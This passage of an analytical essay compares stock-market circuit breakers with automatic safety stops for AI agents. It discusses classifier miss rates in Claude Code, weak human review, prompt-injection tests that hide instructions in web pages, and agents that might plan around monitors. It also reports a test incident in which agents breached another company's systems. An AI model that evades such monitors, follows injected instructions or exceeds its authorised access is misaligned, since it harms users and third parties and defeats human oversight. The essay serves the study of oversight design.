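China's stock market circuit breaker was in force for four trading days. A rise or fall of 5% in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and one of 7% stopped it for the rest of the day. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that the mechanism closed the market on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, half an hour after trading began. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, saying it had amplified volatility.

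The thresholds were tight for such a volatile market. BOFIT says they would have halted trading 20 times during the previous summer. But investors also had other reasons to sell, including the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders. The regulator's spokesman, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*, said the mechanism was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good.

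#### Whether halts speed up selling

An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with falling shares. If many do so, they push the price towards the threshold and make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found the effect in a mathematical model and then looked for signs of it in trading data. They used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts.

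The World Federation of Exchanges reached a different conclusion about the same four days in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. It found that prices stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts, and that traders tended to hold back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. The federation represents exchanges that run these halts, so it has an interest in the result.

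Research on China mostly supports the critics. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the two days of halts failed to stabilise the market and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their individual price ceilings. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

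This evidence is inconclusive because a market close to a threshold is already in trouble and might have become more volatile anyway, and because there have been very few halts to study. The magnet effect seems most likely where thresholds are tight, as they were in China.

A trading halt meets most of the five conditions, since the index is easy to measure and trading in shares stops quickly. The main weakness is that a falling price can be a sensible response to bad news rather than a sign of danger. Chen recommends looking for more direct evidence that trading has become disorderly.

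*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for networks of AI agents that trade with one another. Triggers would include a sudden rise in transactions between agents and a single group taking an unusual share of resources. The response would start with higher transaction costs or a limit on how often an agent may act, and could extend to pausing all non-essential activity. Whoever sets the triggers would first have to learn what normal activity looks like. Stock exchanges changed their threshold several times, even though they had long price records to help them choose it.

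### Automatic stops in AI products

Developers have begun to use automatic stops for agents, often in several layers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists spending caps, restricted access to tools, filters on the model's inputs and on the commands it produces, and ways to undo an action. Engineers can test a spending cap like any other software, but a filter that must judge whether an action is dangerous will block some safe actions and allow some dangerous ones.

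Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for such a filter, which it uses in its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code can normally read files and edit those in the user's project without this check. A fast classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, examines most other actions, and a slower stage re-examines those it flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
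|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false stops but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved.

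At a false-stop rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 500 checked actions in a session would face two false stops on average and would have an 87% chance of at least one. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue after a block and look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If nobody is there, the software ends the process.

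#### Compared with human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester approved or refused an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while a classifier caught 89%. Testers became less careful during a session, catching about 17% early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

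A second channel makes a machine's stop more reliable, but a human reviewer added little here. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful if they had risked losing their own files.

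#### Why the miss rate varies

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded programming sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher outside test, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks. The safeguard missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Even among the types of action that reach the classifier, it missed about 70% of the unauthorised ones.

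These results are compatible because each describes a different mix of actions. But they make it hard to give the classifier anything like a performance level, which is based on failures per hour. The tests measure misses per dangerous action, so an engineer would also need to know how often agents attempt something dangerous. If an agent did so once in 100 hours, a 17% miss rate would let through one dangerous action about every 590 hours. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

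A product can also resist attacks mostly for reasons other than its automatic stop. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used instructions hidden in web pages and other material to try to make agents act against their users. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automatic check. With OpenAI's comparable check, which OpenAI has since updated, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But even without the check, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of Claude's resistance came from the models themselves.

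### Objections to carrying the model over

#### Harms to rights are slow and hard to sense

A small bias took 12 weeks to detect, which supports this objection, but slow harms leave a person more time to judge them.

However, detection is slow partly because each employer looks only at its own figures. If 20 supermarket chains of the same size used the same system and its provider pooled their data, the 1,300 applications would arrive in about four days. The bias would cause about 65 extra rejections across all the chains before the provider detected it, compared with about 1,300 extra rejections if each chain had to detect it alone. The provider would need sensitive data about applicants, which the chains may be unwilling or legally unable to share.

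#### Stopping can itself harm users

A trading halt prevents investors from selling even when they have good reasons to, and an agent that stops halfway through a repair can leave a website offline. Stricter rules also block harmless actions, according to the survey of agent safety.

A more limited stop often does less harm. Claude Code blocks one action before it suspends a session, and the proposed circuit breakers for agents start by slowing them down. Staged execution also helps, because an agent can prepare a change and apply it only after every step has passed its checks. But no software can recall an email that someone has already read. Systems that people depend on continuously, such as the insulin pump, need a fallback as well as a stop.

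#### Thresholds invite gaming

Traders can profit from acting before a halt, whereas a robot scanner's threshold doesn't make people walk faster towards the arm. An AI company that wants fewer interruptions also has a reason to choose a loose limit.

A better trigger can reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that halting trade at a set level of volatility, rather than at a set price, weakens the pull towards the threshold. Outside testers can also check whether a company's limits are too loose.

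This objection is harder to answer for capable agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, examined an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing breached another company's systems (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel said that stopping this incident did not assure control over more capable agents, and it left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. Publishing a contactor's failure rate doesn't change it, but a classifier's miss rate might rise when a more capable agent replaces the one tested. Limits on what an agent can reach are less exposed to this problem because they don't require a detector to recognise bad intentions. Panel member Qinghua Lu suggests the layered safeguards of aviation and medicine as a starting point, but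 warns that they may not be enough as agents become more capable.

#### Automation may displace human responsibility

If a classifier approves a command that deletes a company's records, the user may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the user chose to rely on the classifier. Requiring a person to approve every command would make responsibility look clearer, but Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts. The testers' low detection rate suggests that many of these approvals involve little judgement.

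Trading halts show how people can remain responsible for an automatic stop. The exchanges must take part in tests of the mechanism, report to the SEC within six months of any halt, and review the rules whenever the market falls by 5%. Trading stops without anyone having to decide during the crash, and the exchanges must explain afterwards whether the stop worked. Ahn's requirement that an accountable person approve a restart serves a similar purpose.

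People can also concentrate on fewer, larger decisions. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement by advisers to the European Commission, calls for stronger human oversight where AI is highly autonomous or its effects are hard to reverse. Anthropic's figures give some support to this approach. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans.
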